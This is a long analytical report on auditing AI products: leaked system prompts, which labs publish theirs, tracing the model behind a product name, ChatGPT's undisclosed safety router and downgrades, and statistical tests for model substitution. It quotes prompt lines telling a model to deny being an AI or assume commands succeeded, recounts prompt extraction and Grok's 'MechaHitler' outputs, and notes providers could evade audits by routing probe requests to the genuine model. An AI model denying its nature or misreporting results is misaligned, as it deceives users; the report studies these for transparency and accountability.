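Once enough prompts are in circulation, researchers can compare whole products. *AISPA* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, July 2026) reports an audit of system prompts from 88 commercial products. The researchers judged individual instructions on eight dimensions, including honesty, privacy and respect for the user's choices, and labelled each one protective or problematic for users. A Claude model proposed the labels, six trained annotators screened them, and three experts made the final decisions. An instruction counted as problematic only if all three agreed.

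Of the 88 products, 87 had at least one protective instruction, but only 21 (24%) had one in all eight dimensions. Thirty-four (about 40%) had at least one instruction that worked against users. One prompt included the line "NEVER say you are an AI language model or an assistant." Another instructed the model to assume that a command had worked if the expected output didn't appear. The most common problems involved user control. Many of these were in coding tools and other agents instructed to carry out a plan without asking the user first, which is a real concern but a different one from deception.

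The size of the audit is unclear. The abstract reports 3,249 instructions, but the dataset section reports 2,420 labels on 1,818 passages, and only 74 of those labels are problematic. The proportions of products are safer to quote than these counts.

Lin and colleagues took the prompts from six GitHub collections of leaked or publicly disclosed prompts rather than extracting them themselves. To check that the prompts were authentic, they asked the maintainers, who said they repeated extractions in separate sessions and looked for inconsistencies. They also searched the other five collections for prompts from the same product and measured how much of the text overlapped.

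| Result of the comparison | Prompts |
|---|---|
| Overlap of at least 99% | 8 |
| Overlap above 90%, including those 8 | 12 |
| Overlap above 70%, including those 12 | 22 |
| A match with 70% overlap or less | 28 |
| No match in another collection | 38 |

Only the maintainers' account of their own checks supports the last 38. A low overlap doesn't mean a prompt is fake, since the measure is twice the matching text divided by the combined length of the two versions. One copy of the Claude Opus 4.6 prompt had 102,000 characters, and another, which included full tool descriptions, had 237,000. Even if the longer copy contained every word of the shorter one, the overlap would be only about 60%.

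Lin and colleagues treat the collections as independent, but a high overlap could also come from copying. If one maintainer copied a prompt from another, the two versions would match perfectly whether or not the prompt was real. The audit also did not test whether the instructions predicted the products' behaviour. Most of the prompts are probably genuine in substance, since such leaks have often turned out to be real, but anyone accusing a particular company should confirm its prompt separately.

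The sample isn't representative either, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge. It probably contains too many products whose prompts are easy to extract, so the 40% applies to these 88 products, not the whole market. The share also fell quickly, from 67% among products from the first quarter of 2025 to 29% among those from the last quarter.

Company rankings need even more caution. Anthropic came first, with an average of 62.3 protective instructions per product, but a simple count favours companies that write long prompts. An Anthropic model also proposed the initial labels, although people reviewed them. A company that trains a rule into its model may also not need to put it in the prompt.

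### Which companies publish their prompts

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute found that only Anthropic and xAI published the system prompts of their main models. It found no published prompts from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. By April 2026 Willison described Anthropic as the only major lab that published prompts for its chat products.

Coding tools follow a different pattern, because several companies release the whole program as open source, prompts included.

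| Company | What outsiders can read | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Prompts for Claude's website and mobile apps, with a log of changes | Descriptions of the model's tools; the prompts of Claude Code |
| xAI | Grok prompts on GitHub, including text that it adds to API requests | At least one prompt that it used in July 2025 |
| OpenAI | Prompts in its coding tool Codex CLI | ChatGPT's prompts; the hidden text in GPT-5's API |
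| Google | Prompts in its coding tool Gemini CLI | The Gemini chatbot's prompts |

The omissions can be large. Willison put the constitution at more than ten times the length of the published prompt for Opus 4.5, which implies a prompt of around 3,500 tokens. The extraction slides give a prompt of about 43,000 tokens for the same model. On those figures, Anthropic published less than a tenth of it. The missing part was mostly about tools and files, but it can still matter to users because it governs what the model does with those tools and files.

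xAI's omission had more serious consequences. In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic replies and called itself "MechaHitler". Willison read the published prompts and guessed that two of their lines were responsible. xAI's postmortem, its account of what had gone wrong, blamed other text, including "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". That text had never been in the public files, which xAI updated by hand. People who trusted the published version had been looking for the cause in the wrong place.

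A European code of practice for AI companies asks its signatories to include the system prompt in a report on each model. The measure doesn't require them to publish it.

### Reasons for secrecy

Companies have several reasons to keep prompts private. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) lists protecting proprietary methods and preventing prompt injection, in which someone inserts commands that override a model's instructions. Companies also worry that users who know the safety rules will find ways around them.

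Neumann and colleagues surveyed 109 people about system prompt transparency. Most considered security risks (73%) and misuse (57%) valid objections, but 89% still wanted some transparency, including 21% who said it depended on the situation. Full prompts were the most popular format, at 27%, just ahead of summaries at 23%. The general public may well care less, because the participants used AI often, rated their knowledge of it fairly highly, and only 12% had been unaware that system prompts existed.

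The security argument is weak because secrecy doesn't work. Liu got back into Bing's prompt within days of losing access, and by July 2025 the most popular collection of leaked prompts had 65,900 stars, GitHub's version of a bookmark. Attackers know where to find leaked prompts, while most customers don't. Companies have a better case for withholding details of tools or of how a product detects abuse, since publishing them would at least save an attacker some work. That case doesn't extend to an instruction like the one that shielded Musk and Trump, which had no security purpose.

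Lin and colleagues propose a compromise in which independent auditors review prompts in confidence before a product launches, and the public learns whether the product passed. This would cover companies that refuse to publish their prompts, but a prompt can change after the review. Neumann and colleagues record edits to Grok's prompt on 9, 12 and 15 July 2025, all of which a review before launch would have missed. Willison suggested that xAI have the public files update automatically whenever a new prompt goes live. Outsiders could then see each change as it happened, though they would still need to test occasionally whether the public files matched the prompt in use.

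## Identifying the model behind a product name

A recovered prompt shows how a company steers its model, but usually doesn't identify the model. A product name can refer to another company's model, or to several models, any of which may answer. To find out which model replied, investigators mostly rely on labels that the company's software leaves in network traffic and exported data. If they find no labels, they look for traits the model acquired in training.

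| Evidence | What it supports | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier in network traffic | The software asked for, or received, a model under that label | The company chooses the label and may reuse an old one |
| Field in exported data | The company's system recorded that model for the message | Nobody outside may know what the field means, and it can be wrong |
| Tokenizer behaviour | The answer came from a model that splits text in this way | Related models share a tokenizer |
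| Shared errors | Two models have a common base or common training data | Models pick up mistakes from other models' published answers |
| The model's own statement | Very little | The model may be repeating its prompt or its training data |

A tokenizer is the program that cuts text into tokens before the model processes it. Companies often build their own, so an unusual word may be one token for one model and three for another. An investigator can ask a model to repeat a chosen text, cap the answer at ten tokens and see where it breaks off. If it breaks off where Claude's tokenizer would end the tenth token and Llama's would not, the model is unlikely to be a Llama. The test can't distinguish a base model from customised versions of it, because they normally keep the same tokenizer.

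Good models agree on most correct answers, so a shared odd mistake is stronger evidence that two products use the same model. But developers often train models on text that other models wrote, which passes on the mistakes and sometimes the other model's name. A model that calls itself Claude may have learned from Claude's answers without any connection to Anthropic's servers.

### Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5

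Cursor launched Composer 2 on 19 March 2026. The full identifier Fynn found in the tool's traffic was "accounts/anysphere/models/kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast", and most of it is easy to read.

| Part | Likely meaning | Later support |
|---|---|---|
| accounts/anysphere/models | A model in the account of Anysphere, the company behind Cursor | Moonshot said that Cursor used an outside hosting platform |
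| kimi-k2p5 | Kimi K2.5, with "p" for the decimal point | Cursor named this base model |
| rl | Reinforcement learning, or training by reward | Cursor described this training |
| 0317 | 17 March, two days before the launch | None |
| s515 | Possibly a step in the training run | None |
| fast | The faster of two versions on sale | Cursor offered one and made it the default |

The Kimi name in Cursor's traffic was strong evidence that Kimi was involved, since Cursor had little other reason to put it there. The label could still have been left over from an experiment, so Cursor's confirmation mattered. Fynn also read too much into the label when he concluded that Composer 2 was "just Kimi K2.5 with RL". Cursor describes another stage before the reinforcement learning, in which it continued training the base model on a large dataset made up mostly of code.

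Reports differ on what Cursor said about Kimi's contribution to Composer 2. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) puts it at about a quarter of the compute, while The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) puts it at a quarter of the pretraining, which would be a different quantity. Outsiders can't check either version. Kimi may also account for much more than a quarter of Composer 2's ability, since a share of compute doesn't measure how much of the ability it produced.

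Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger called it "a miss" not to mention Kimi in the launch post and promised to do so for the next model. In a 20 March post that Willison (2026) quotes, Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor was using Kimi K2.5 through the hosting company Fireworks AI "as part of an authorized commercial partnership". Cursor therefore had permission to use the model, contrary to what had been suspected. VentureBeat still raised the possibility that Cursor had not met the licence's attribution terms.

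The accounts differ on who made the discovery. VentureBeat credits Fynn, whose post drew 2.6 million views, while The Decoder writes that the connection came out after Kimi employees had examined the model. Both may have investigated, but the coverage gives only Fynn's evidence in enough detail for a reader to judge. The next version, Composer 2.5, also uses Kimi K2.5. This time *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* could name the base model, and listed only the additional training data as undisclosed.

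### Reflection 70B

If a company's server passes requests on to another company's model, the customer may never be told which model is answering. Users accused the makers of Reflection 70B of doing this in September 2024. Matt Shumer, who ran a small company called HyperWrite, had claimed on 5 September that his customised version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B was the best open model in the world. He reported scores of 99.2% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and 79.7% on the harder MATH test.

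According to Air Street Press' *Reflections on Reflection*, the independent testing company Artificial Analysis found two days later that the downloadable model did worse than the Llama model it came from. Shumer said the upload had gone wrong and gave the testers access to the "real" model through a private API. On 9 September they reported that this version did better but still fell short of his scores, and that they could not verify which model was behind the API.

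Others tested the API through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers. In a Hugging Face discussion that gileneo opened, users listed their reasons for thinking that the API relayed Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It split text into tokens and reacted to a particular tag as Claude does, and it appeared to filter out the word "Claude". The apparent filtering matters most for judging intent, because someone who had connected the wrong model by accident would have had no reason to hide its name. As the accusations spread, the model behind the API seemed to change to GPT-4o, then GPT-4o mini, then a Llama model.

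One defender replied that he had run the downloadable model on his own machine and couldn't reproduce any of this. In a second discussion by gileneo (2024), others pointed out that his test didn't address the accusation, which was that the API used a different model from the downloadable one. They therefore expected that he wouldn't be able to reproduce the API's behaviour locally. A tester called Kristoph also ran a later version on a set of hard exam questions. It scored within one or two percentage points of ordinary Llama 3.1 70B in nearly every subject, and three points higher in maths.

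Sahil Chaudhary, whose company Glaive had supplied the training data and run the API, first said he couldn't explain the answers mentioning Claude either. In a postmortem about a month later, he attributed some of the inflated scores to a bug in the evaluation code, according to VentureBeat's *Reflection 70B saga continues as training data provider releases post-mortem report* (2024). The corrected scores were 95.2% on GSM8K and 70.8% on MATH, and two of the six scores rose slightly. Chaudhary denied having used Claude or filtered any words. He said some of the odd behaviour was reproducible, and he released the weights, data and code so that others could check.

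The bug may well explain the scores, but not the tokenizer evidence. Training on another model's text could explain why a model says it is Claude, and one user found the phrase "as an AI language model" many times in the released data, which suggests that much of it came from ChatGPT. But such training doesn't change how a model splits text into tokens. Another user noted that a month was long enough to train a new model that would call itself Claude, so the released files could not show what the API had been running in September. The API probably passed requests to Claude for a time, though Chaudhary never admitted it.

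### The safety router in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), dated 2 September, said that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of "acute distress", to a reasoning model "regardless of which model a person first selected". On 27 September a user on X reported that these switches were happening and that they went beyond what OpenAI had described.

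The most detailed outside account came a day later from Lex (2025), in *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*. Lex examined the data attached to 48 exchanges. In the rerouted ones, a field showed that an "autoswitcher" had taken over, and the field for the answering model read "gpt-5-chat-safety", a name OpenAI had not documented. None of the triggering prompts Lex quotes shows distress. In one, the user just told the chatbot, which they called Nexus, that something was welcome.

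Lex also compared two similar requests. "Distil that last reply for me" went to the ordinary GPT-5, and "That's amazing, Nexus. Distil it now for me" went to the safety model. Lex took this as proof that emotional framing set off the router. That is a reasonable guess, but the second prompt added praise and a name, the two requests came at different points in the chat, and Lex tried each only once. Repeating both requests in fresh conversations, changing one thing at a time, would have been a much better test.

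Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, replied on 28 September that OpenAI was testing a safety router that might switch models when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics" (quoted in Willison, 2025). He said that the router worked message by message and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. His statement confirmed the users' main finding and described a broader trigger than acute distress. The Decoder reported that users had identified a second special model, apparently for prompts that might ask for something illegal, and that ChatGPT did not notify people when it switched models.

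Lex went further and called the system a "para-social relationship moderator" and possibly a deceptive trade practice. The data show that the router acted on some harmless messages, but they can't establish its purpose, because a detector that OpenAI had deliberately set to be cautious could equally produce this result. The 48 exchanges also come from one user's chats, so they don't show how often this happened to other people. Nield's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* describes a simpler complaint from paying customers, that they could neither turn the router off nor easily see when it acted.

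### Ordinary reasons for a smaller model

By 2026 OpenAI had several documented reasons for giving a user a different model, including usage limits. Vaughan (2026), in *The Silent Model Downgrade Problem*, writes that ChatGPT's Plus and Go subscribers got 160 GPT-5.5 messages every three hours and then a "mini" model, with no on-screen notice. A heavy user who found the mini model's name in the data would have discovered something OpenAI's help pages already described.

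OpenAI also switched models when it suspected hacking. On 12 February 2026 a programmer noticed that Codex had become slower and felt different since the morning. The log posted in *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026) listed GPT-5.2 as the model that had answered. OpenAI was treating GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity, and classifiers were sending suspicious requests to the older, less capable model. OpenAI planned to add notifications, according to a company notice quoted in the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*. Vaughan (2026) reports in *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* that by the end of April users could see a notice as well as the log entry. Vaughan also found dozens of reports of ordinary programming work setting off the classifier.

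### The ChatGPT downgrade reports of 2026

In the spring, LyraHalewick, a translator and subscriber, selected GPT-5.5 Thinking but kept getting answers labelled GPT-5.4 Thinking. LyraHalewick had noticed a change in style on 29 April, the day the problem began. *GPT-5.5 thinking silently routed to 5.4 for 8 days*, LyraHalewick's post on OpenAI's forum, reports that in the exported conversations the "default_model_slug" field named GPT-5.5, the selected model, while "resolved_model_slug" named GPT-5.4 on every message.

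Another user in the thread had contrary evidence. The same message was labelled GPT-5.5 in the Android app and GPT-5.4 in the web browser. This user asked the model what it was in at least 20 messages, and it always named the selected version. That suggested a display fault, although the model may have been repeating a name in its instructions. The label went back to 5.5 after about two weeks, and OpenAI did not explain in the thread what had gone wrong.

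"Resolved" most naturally means the model that OpenAI's system settled on after applying its rules. The two fields are good evidence that the system distinguished the requested model from another one, and the translator's impression fits that reading. But a logging error could also produce a wrong value. The same uncertainty applies to *Codex Analytics shows GPT-5.4 for most turns*, in which a customer's usage page attributed most of 8,558 turns in a month to GPT-5.4, although the customer had set the tool to GPT-5.5 and never chosen GPT-5.4.

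The summer reports were more serious because the replacement was a much smaller model. In *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded*, subscribers paying $100 or $200 a month for ChatGPT Pro said they had selected GPT-5.6 Pro but found "gpt-5-5-mini" in the resolved field. Several posted details from HAR files, which are logs of network requests that a browser can save. Some had been complaining to customer support since 10 July.

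Users also tested whether the label matched what they received. One sent the same difficult prompt in five modes and ranked the answers without knowing which mode had produced each. Pro came last, below even Instant, the fastest mode. The tester partly acknowledged that a single prompt can't establish much, but the Pro answers also tended to start almost immediately, which is strange for a mode that should reason at length. In the related thread *Possible GPT-5.6 Sol routing mismatch*, a user who had selected high reasoning effort got an instant answer to an astrophysics problem, with errors the user did not expect from a reasoning model. Statistical tests on the returned text could have made these comparisons much more reliable.

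Upgrading from the $100 plan to the $200 plan made no difference for one subscriber. Another found that a friend's account, used more heavily on the same device, worked normally for five days. That makes a device fault unlikely and suggests that OpenAI's system handled the accounts differently.

Some subscribers suspected that OpenAI made the switch to save computing power for new models. Others suspected that it was cracking down on shared accounts or on people buying subscriptions in cheaper countries. The metadata contain no reason for the switch, but one user's experience gives the second theory some support. This user had used a VPN, which disguises a computer's location, and saw a banner about suspicious activity after four days of silent downgrades to the smaller model. However, a new account without a VPN didn't solve the problem.

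OpenAI closed the Pro thread, *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded*, with a statement that access to some models may be "temporarily limited based on account activity, even when a paid subscription is active". It was "unable to provide additional details about these checks". The company also said that it had worked on improving the behaviour, but that the behaviour would not stop completely. This makes deliberate restrictions the most likely explanation for at least some of the cases. OpenAI's work on the behaviour suggests that the checks had also restricted people they shouldn't have, or had worked in an unintended way.

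The statement didn't address subscribers' main questions, including whether the downgraded messages had counted against their Pro allowance. It also didn't explain why the screen kept showing the model they had selected. OpenAI's help page *Troubleshooting Model Feature Access Issues* lists usage limits and possible violations of its terms among the reasons for restricting access, and describes a notification or a disabled menu option. OpenAI did show these signs in some cases. *Why is ChatGPT Pro temporarily limited on my account?*, written by a subscriber, describes the Pro model greyed out with a message to contact support.

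Readers can't tell from the reports how many accounts had the problem, because people whose model works normally have no reason to join such a thread, and one person may post about several accounts. Only OpenAI could supply the number, and it didn't.

### How routing affects safety claims

Routing can make a product safer. A person in crisis may have selected GPT-4o, an older model, because of its warmth. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that clinicians compared answers to difficult conversations from GPT-4o and an updated GPT-5. The newer model gave 52% fewer undesired answers on suicide and self-harm, and 39% fewer on psychosis, mania and similar emergencies. If those figures hold in ordinary use, moving the conversation to the newer model protects the user, regardless of which model the menu shows. However, the clinicians evaluated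 an October update, not the model the router was using in September.

A protective router will also raise many false alarms, because the conversations it is meant to catch are rare. OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Suppose a detector catches 99% of those messages and wrongly flags 1% of all others. In 100,000 messages, it would find about 50 real cases and raise about 1,000 false alarms. Users like Lex could easily collect harmless prompts that trigger it, even if the detector was very accurate and OpenAI's intentions were good.

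Routing can also mean that the model that answers is not the one the company tested, so a customer who unknowingly gets GPT-5.5 mini may be relying on the system card for GPT-5.6. Outside investigators can make the same mistake and publish the mini model's refusal rate under the name "GPT-5.6 Pro". Because ChatGPT can switch models on any message, they need to save the resolved field for every answer, and preferably use more than one account.

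OpenAI has used a more open method for programmers. When its systems detected too much suspicious activity from a customer using GPT-5.3-Codex through the API, they were to return a "cyber_policy" error instead of an answer from another model. Such an error could help an attacker work out what triggers the classifier, and it would be a poor reply to someone in distress. In that case, ChatGPT could still switch to the safer model and show that model's name next to the answer.

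## Statistical tests for a substituted model

ChatGPT subscribers who suspected a downgrade could at least look for a model label in their data. Developers who use a model through an API often get back only text, or a label that the seller can set to anything, so they have to compare the replies with what the claimed model would have written.

### The substitution problem

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) state the problem formally in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* In essence, a provider claims to serve a model M but answers a share ρ of requests, picked at random, with a cheaper substitute M′. An investigator sends N requests and sees N replies, each of which comes from the mixture

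(1 − ρ) × M + ρ × M′

The null hypothesis, which the test may reject, is that the provider is honest and ρ is zero. The test's false-alarm rate is the probability that it flags an honest provider. Its power is the probability that it flags a provider that substitutes models at a given rate.

If ρ is 10%, the investigator needs only 22 requests for a 90% chance of getting at least one reply from the substitute, since 1 − 0.9²² is about 0.90. But the investigator may still not detect the substitution, because they don't know which model wrote each reply, and a decent substitute mostly writes things that M could have written too.

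Suppose 2% of M's own replies look odd by some measure, and the investigator sends 200 requests and flags the provider if eight or more replies look odd. The false-alarm rate is then about 5%. Now suppose the provider has a ρ of 10%, so about 20 of the 200 replies come from the substitute. The test catches this provider only about a fifth of the time if 10% of the substitute's replies look odd, but about 96% of the time if half of them do.

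### Comparing two samples of text

Most current tests build on *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024). The paper's method works for models with open weights, because the investigator can run a reference copy. The investigator sends the same prompts to the copy and to the provider's endpoint (the network address where it serves the model), and tests whether the two sets of replies could have come from the same source.

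The test measures the similarity of two replies by counting the positions at which they have the same token. If both sets of replies come from the same model, a reply should be about as similar to those in the other set as to those in its own. The test statistic is the average similarity within the first set, plus the average within the second, minus twice the average between them. To find out how large this statistic could be by chance, the investigator can shuffle the replies between the two sets many times and recalculate it each time.

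With 25 prompts and an average of ten replies to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against changes such as watermarking and quantisation (storing a model's weights at lower precision to save memory). It always distinguished entirely different models, except for some pairs within the Llama family, where its power was about 75%.

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints for four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, at less than a dollar per audit. Eleven gave replies that differed from those of Meta's published weights. Perplexity failed every test, and its version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Perplexity's replies were also less varied than the reference, so a different sampling setting, rather than a swapped model, could explain the difference. One of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints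 all passed. The researchers disclose this and state that no provider saw the results before publication.

Cai and colleagues tried this test and several simpler ones on quantised models, which a provider might be tempted to substitute because they cost less to run and are nearly as good.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Train a classifier to recognise the model's style | About 50% accuracy between a model and its quantised version, no better than guessing |
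| Ask the model what it is | At best the family name; under 5% success on details such as size, and a system prompt can change the answer |
| Compare benchmark scores | 78.2% for Llama 3 70B on a general knowledge test and 77.8% for its quantised version |
| Turn off randomness and look for identical replies | No exact match between commercial APIs and a local copy in 100 queries |
| Model equality test | Power of about 5% when the quantised version wrote 20% of the replies |

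The test also flagged 5% of honest providers, so the last result means it was useless against this kind of mixing. On smaller models, its power stayed below 20% even when the quantised version wrote every reply.

However, a model's own quantised version is one of the hardest substitutes to detect. Earlier work with the same kind of classifier told different models apart with about 98% accuracy. The table therefore doesn't show that a provider could replace a large model with an unrelated small one without being detected.

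Log-probabilities, which measure how likely each token was under the model, gave a much stronger signal. But many providers don't return them, and the investigator still needs a reference copy. Cai and colleagues consider hardware attestation more promising. In this approach, the processor certifies what it is running, but providers would have to offer it.

### Why honest providers differ

Two honest providers can serve the same weights and return measurably different text. Each provider chooses the temperature, which controls how randomly each token is picked. Providers may also exclude unlikely tokens, penalise repetition or add a default system prompt, usually without documenting it. An investigator who compares a provider with a single reference set-up could mistake a repetition penalty for a cheaper model.

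The null hypothesis therefore has to be composite, meaning that it covers many possibilities. The provider counts as honest if at least one legitimate configuration of M could have produced the replies. Gao and colleagues used a small version of this idea, flagging an endpoint only if it differed from the reference at both full and half precision. Allowing a wider range of configurations protects more honest providers but also makes dishonest ones harder to detect.

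### How API-TAIL works

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, October 2026) starts from the observation that an honest provider's settings tend to make all its replies slightly more or less predictable, whereas a substitute adds individual replies that M would have been unlikely to write.

1. Score each reply. The investigator runs M locally and calculates the probability it would have given to each token in the reply. A token's surprisal is the negative logarithm of that probability, so unlikely tokens have high surprisal. Some passages are hard to predict for any model, so the method subtracts the surprisal that M would expect in its own text at each point. It then divides by the standard deviation:

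   z = (total surprisal − expected surprisal) ÷ standard deviation

   If a reply has a total surprisal of 41 where M would expect 26, with a standard deviation of 5, then z is 3.

2. Choose one temperature for the whole batch. The z scores depend on the temperature that the investigator assumes. The method tries 151 values between 0.30 and 1.80 and keeps the one at which the scores add up to nearly zero. This absorbs settings that shift the whole batch.

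3. Count the replies with a z score above 3. If honest scores followed a normal curve exactly, only about one reply in 740 would score that high, or 0.27 in a batch of 200.

4. Compare the count with a threshold. The investigator generates replies from M under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations, simulates many honest audits for each, and finds the count that no more than 5% of those audits exceed. The highest of these counts becomes the threshold.

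For 200 requests, the thresholds were between 5 and 8, depending on the model and the type of reply. Real configurations evidently produce far more odd replies than the normal curve predicts, so simulating them is essential.

### What API-TAIL can and can't detect

Mei and colleagues tested the method on 26 endpoints they judged honest, which serve two open models, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B and Google's Gemma-4-31B-it. The worst false-alarm rate was 0.069, below their limit of 0.10. But they had to rely on documentation and a short check of the temperature setting to judge which endpoints were honest. If one of the 26 was secretly substituting a model, failing to detect it would have counted as a success.

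An audit of 200 requests cost less than $0.16 in API charges and used two to eight minutes of graphics processor time. To measure power, the researchers mixed real replies from substitutes with replies they generated from M. The table gives the power when 10% of the 200 replies came from the substitute. Short replies had at most 30 tokens and were generated at a fixed temperature, while long replies had up to 400 tokens and were generated with the provider's default settings.

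| Claimed model | Substitute | Short replies | Long replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B from another provider | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B from its developer | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.00 | 1.00 |
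| Gemma-4-31B-it | Qwen3.8-27B | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 0.89 | 1.00 |

Power was at least 0.69 in 13 of the 16 settings. All three exceptions involved Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of the claimed model. With long replies from the developer's own platform, the test never detected the substitute. More data barely helped, as power was only 0.07 even with 400 requests and 25% substitution. The same release was much easier to detect when it came from another provider, so the developer's settings probably explain part of the failure.

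This failure may matter less in practice because a previous release of the same size costs about as much to run, so a provider would save little by substituting it. Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative that would save money, was much easier to detect. But a pass gives customers little assurance that a provider has upgraded to the new release.

A flag doesn't prove substitution either. One Qwen provider openly adds its own system prompt, and API-TAIL flagged it in 79% of audits with short replies and 99% of audits with long ones. The test also flagged the Qwen developer's own endpoint 27% of the time on short replies when Mei and colleagues left out configurations with repetition or similar penalties. A flag means that the replies don't fit M under any configuration the investigator included. How far to trust a flag also depends on how common substitution is.

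The company TokenRhythm Technologies wrote the paper and ran the comparison with rival methods. Model equality testing had a power of 0.00 against 10% substitution under the same composite threshold. The company had adapted the test to use two replies per prompt, but a separate check on Qwen with the original ten also gave 0.00. The company fixed the thresholds and comparisons before it scored any of the collected replies, which makes it harder to pick flattering results. An independent replication would still be useful, especially with providers who combine substitution with unusual settings, because the genuine replies in the simulated audits always came from M's default configuration.

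### Checking closed models against a trusted endpoint

The main limit of API-TAIL is that the investigator must be able to run the claimed model. That rules out closed models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.

If the suspect is a reseller, investigators can use the developer's official API as the reference. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, repeatedly ask a model to pick from a short list of letters, numbers or colours. Models favour some options even when asked to choose at random, so the pattern of choices can be used as a fingerprint. Once the investigator has a stored fingerprint of the official model, an audit takes 250 requests spread over five questions and costs between $0.003 and $0.048. Detection rates were high across 240 pairings of 16 models, in which one model fully replaced the other.

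*One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) describes an even shorter test that needs only one token per reply. With about 120 queries, it had an equal error rate of 10.6%, meaning that it rejected about one in ten genuine models and accepted about one in ten other models as genuine. The test is accurate enough for choosing which endpoints to examine more closely, but far too unreliable to support an accusation of substitution.

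*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) describes IRIS, a related method that can also estimate ρ. The tester requests random numbers or strings and counts the replies that look odd for the claimed model. In the earlier example, 2% of M's replies and 50% of the substitute's looked odd. If 6.8% of a provider's replies look odd, the estimate is (6.8 − 2) ÷ (50 − 2), or 10%. For pairs of models that differed enough for the test to work, IRIS detected 30% substitution with an average power of 0.85 and a false-alarm rate of 0.017.

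These methods compare a provider with one reference set-up, so ordinary differences in service can trigger them. Miao and colleagues found that changing the configuration alone could make the test reject an unchanged model. When Zhang, Zhang and Qin used IRIS to compare providers of the same open model, it flagged 14 of 15 pairs, which they attribute to quantisation and differences in the underlying software. A flag from such a sensitive test is weak evidence that a provider has cheated.

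Providers could also recognise hundreds of requests for random numbers and send only those to the genuine model. API-TAIL is harder to evade this way because it uses ordinary prompts and needs only one reply to each.

A similar comparison might have helped the ChatGPT Pro subscribers who suspected a downgrade. One of them had a friend whose account worked normally, and could have used that account as the reference, with saved preferences turned off on both. A clear difference would have shown that the accounts were treated differently, but not which model each was using.

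### Detecting change against an earlier baseline

An investigator who suspects that a developer's own API is serving a substituted model has no independent copy to compare it with. The investigator can still record how the API behaves now and check later whether it has changed.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheap way to detect a changed model. At a temperature of zero, a model should always pick the most probable token. For a few inputs, two tokens are nearly tied, and the choice varies from run to run. Even a tiny change to the model tends to break the tie, so one of the tokens stops appearing. To find such inputs, the investigator sends many short prompts three times each and keeps those that get different answers.

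In laboratory tests, the researchers altered small open models by different amounts, for example with extra training. The method scored a changed model higher than an unchanged one about 90% of the time. The researchers then checked 53 commercial endpoints once a day for 23 days, taking three samples for each of up to five prompts, and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of them, a switch from Mistral 7B to Ministral 3 14B, a different and larger model. Hourly checks would cost about $0.52 per endpoint per year.

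The method requires access to the first token the model produces. It failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, and it would probably fail on many leading reasoning models for the same reason. A detected change could also come from a legitimate update, a new system prompt or a different processor. If the provider was already using a substitute when the investigator recorded the baseline, the method won't detect it as long as the substitute stays in place.

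Knowing when an endpoint changed can help an investigator check safety claims, even without knowing what changed. If the change came a month after the company published a system card, the investigator can ask whether the card's test results still apply.

### Measurements of resellers

Three studies from 2026 tested resellers that claim to offer well-known models, usually at lower prices or in countries where the official service isn't available. All three used the developers' own APIs as references, so their results are evidence about the resellers, not about OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

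*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 such services in the code behind 187 research papers. The researchers tested 24 endpoints from three of the services with LLMmap, a tool that compares a model's answers with those of known models. Eleven (46%) appeared to serve a different model from the one advertised. On endpoints whose true model the researchers knew, LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of genuine cases and missed 5% of substitutions, while model equality testing wrongly flagged 4.7% and missed 18.7%.

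LLMmap is less convincing when it names the substitute. It identified two resellers' GPT-5 as GLM-4-9B, a small open model. But on a set of competition maths problems, the resellers' endpoints scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5, scores that a model of that size could hardly reach. LLMmap picks the closest match from its list, and even GLM-4-9B was a poor match for both endpoints. The endpoints probably did differ from the official service in some way, but the evidence that they were running GLM-4-9B is weak.

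Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the identity check at all three resellers, but its accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37%, compared with 84% through Google's API. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the resellers had switched off or limited the model's reasoning. That would matter to a customer as much as a substituted model, and an identity check alone would miss it.

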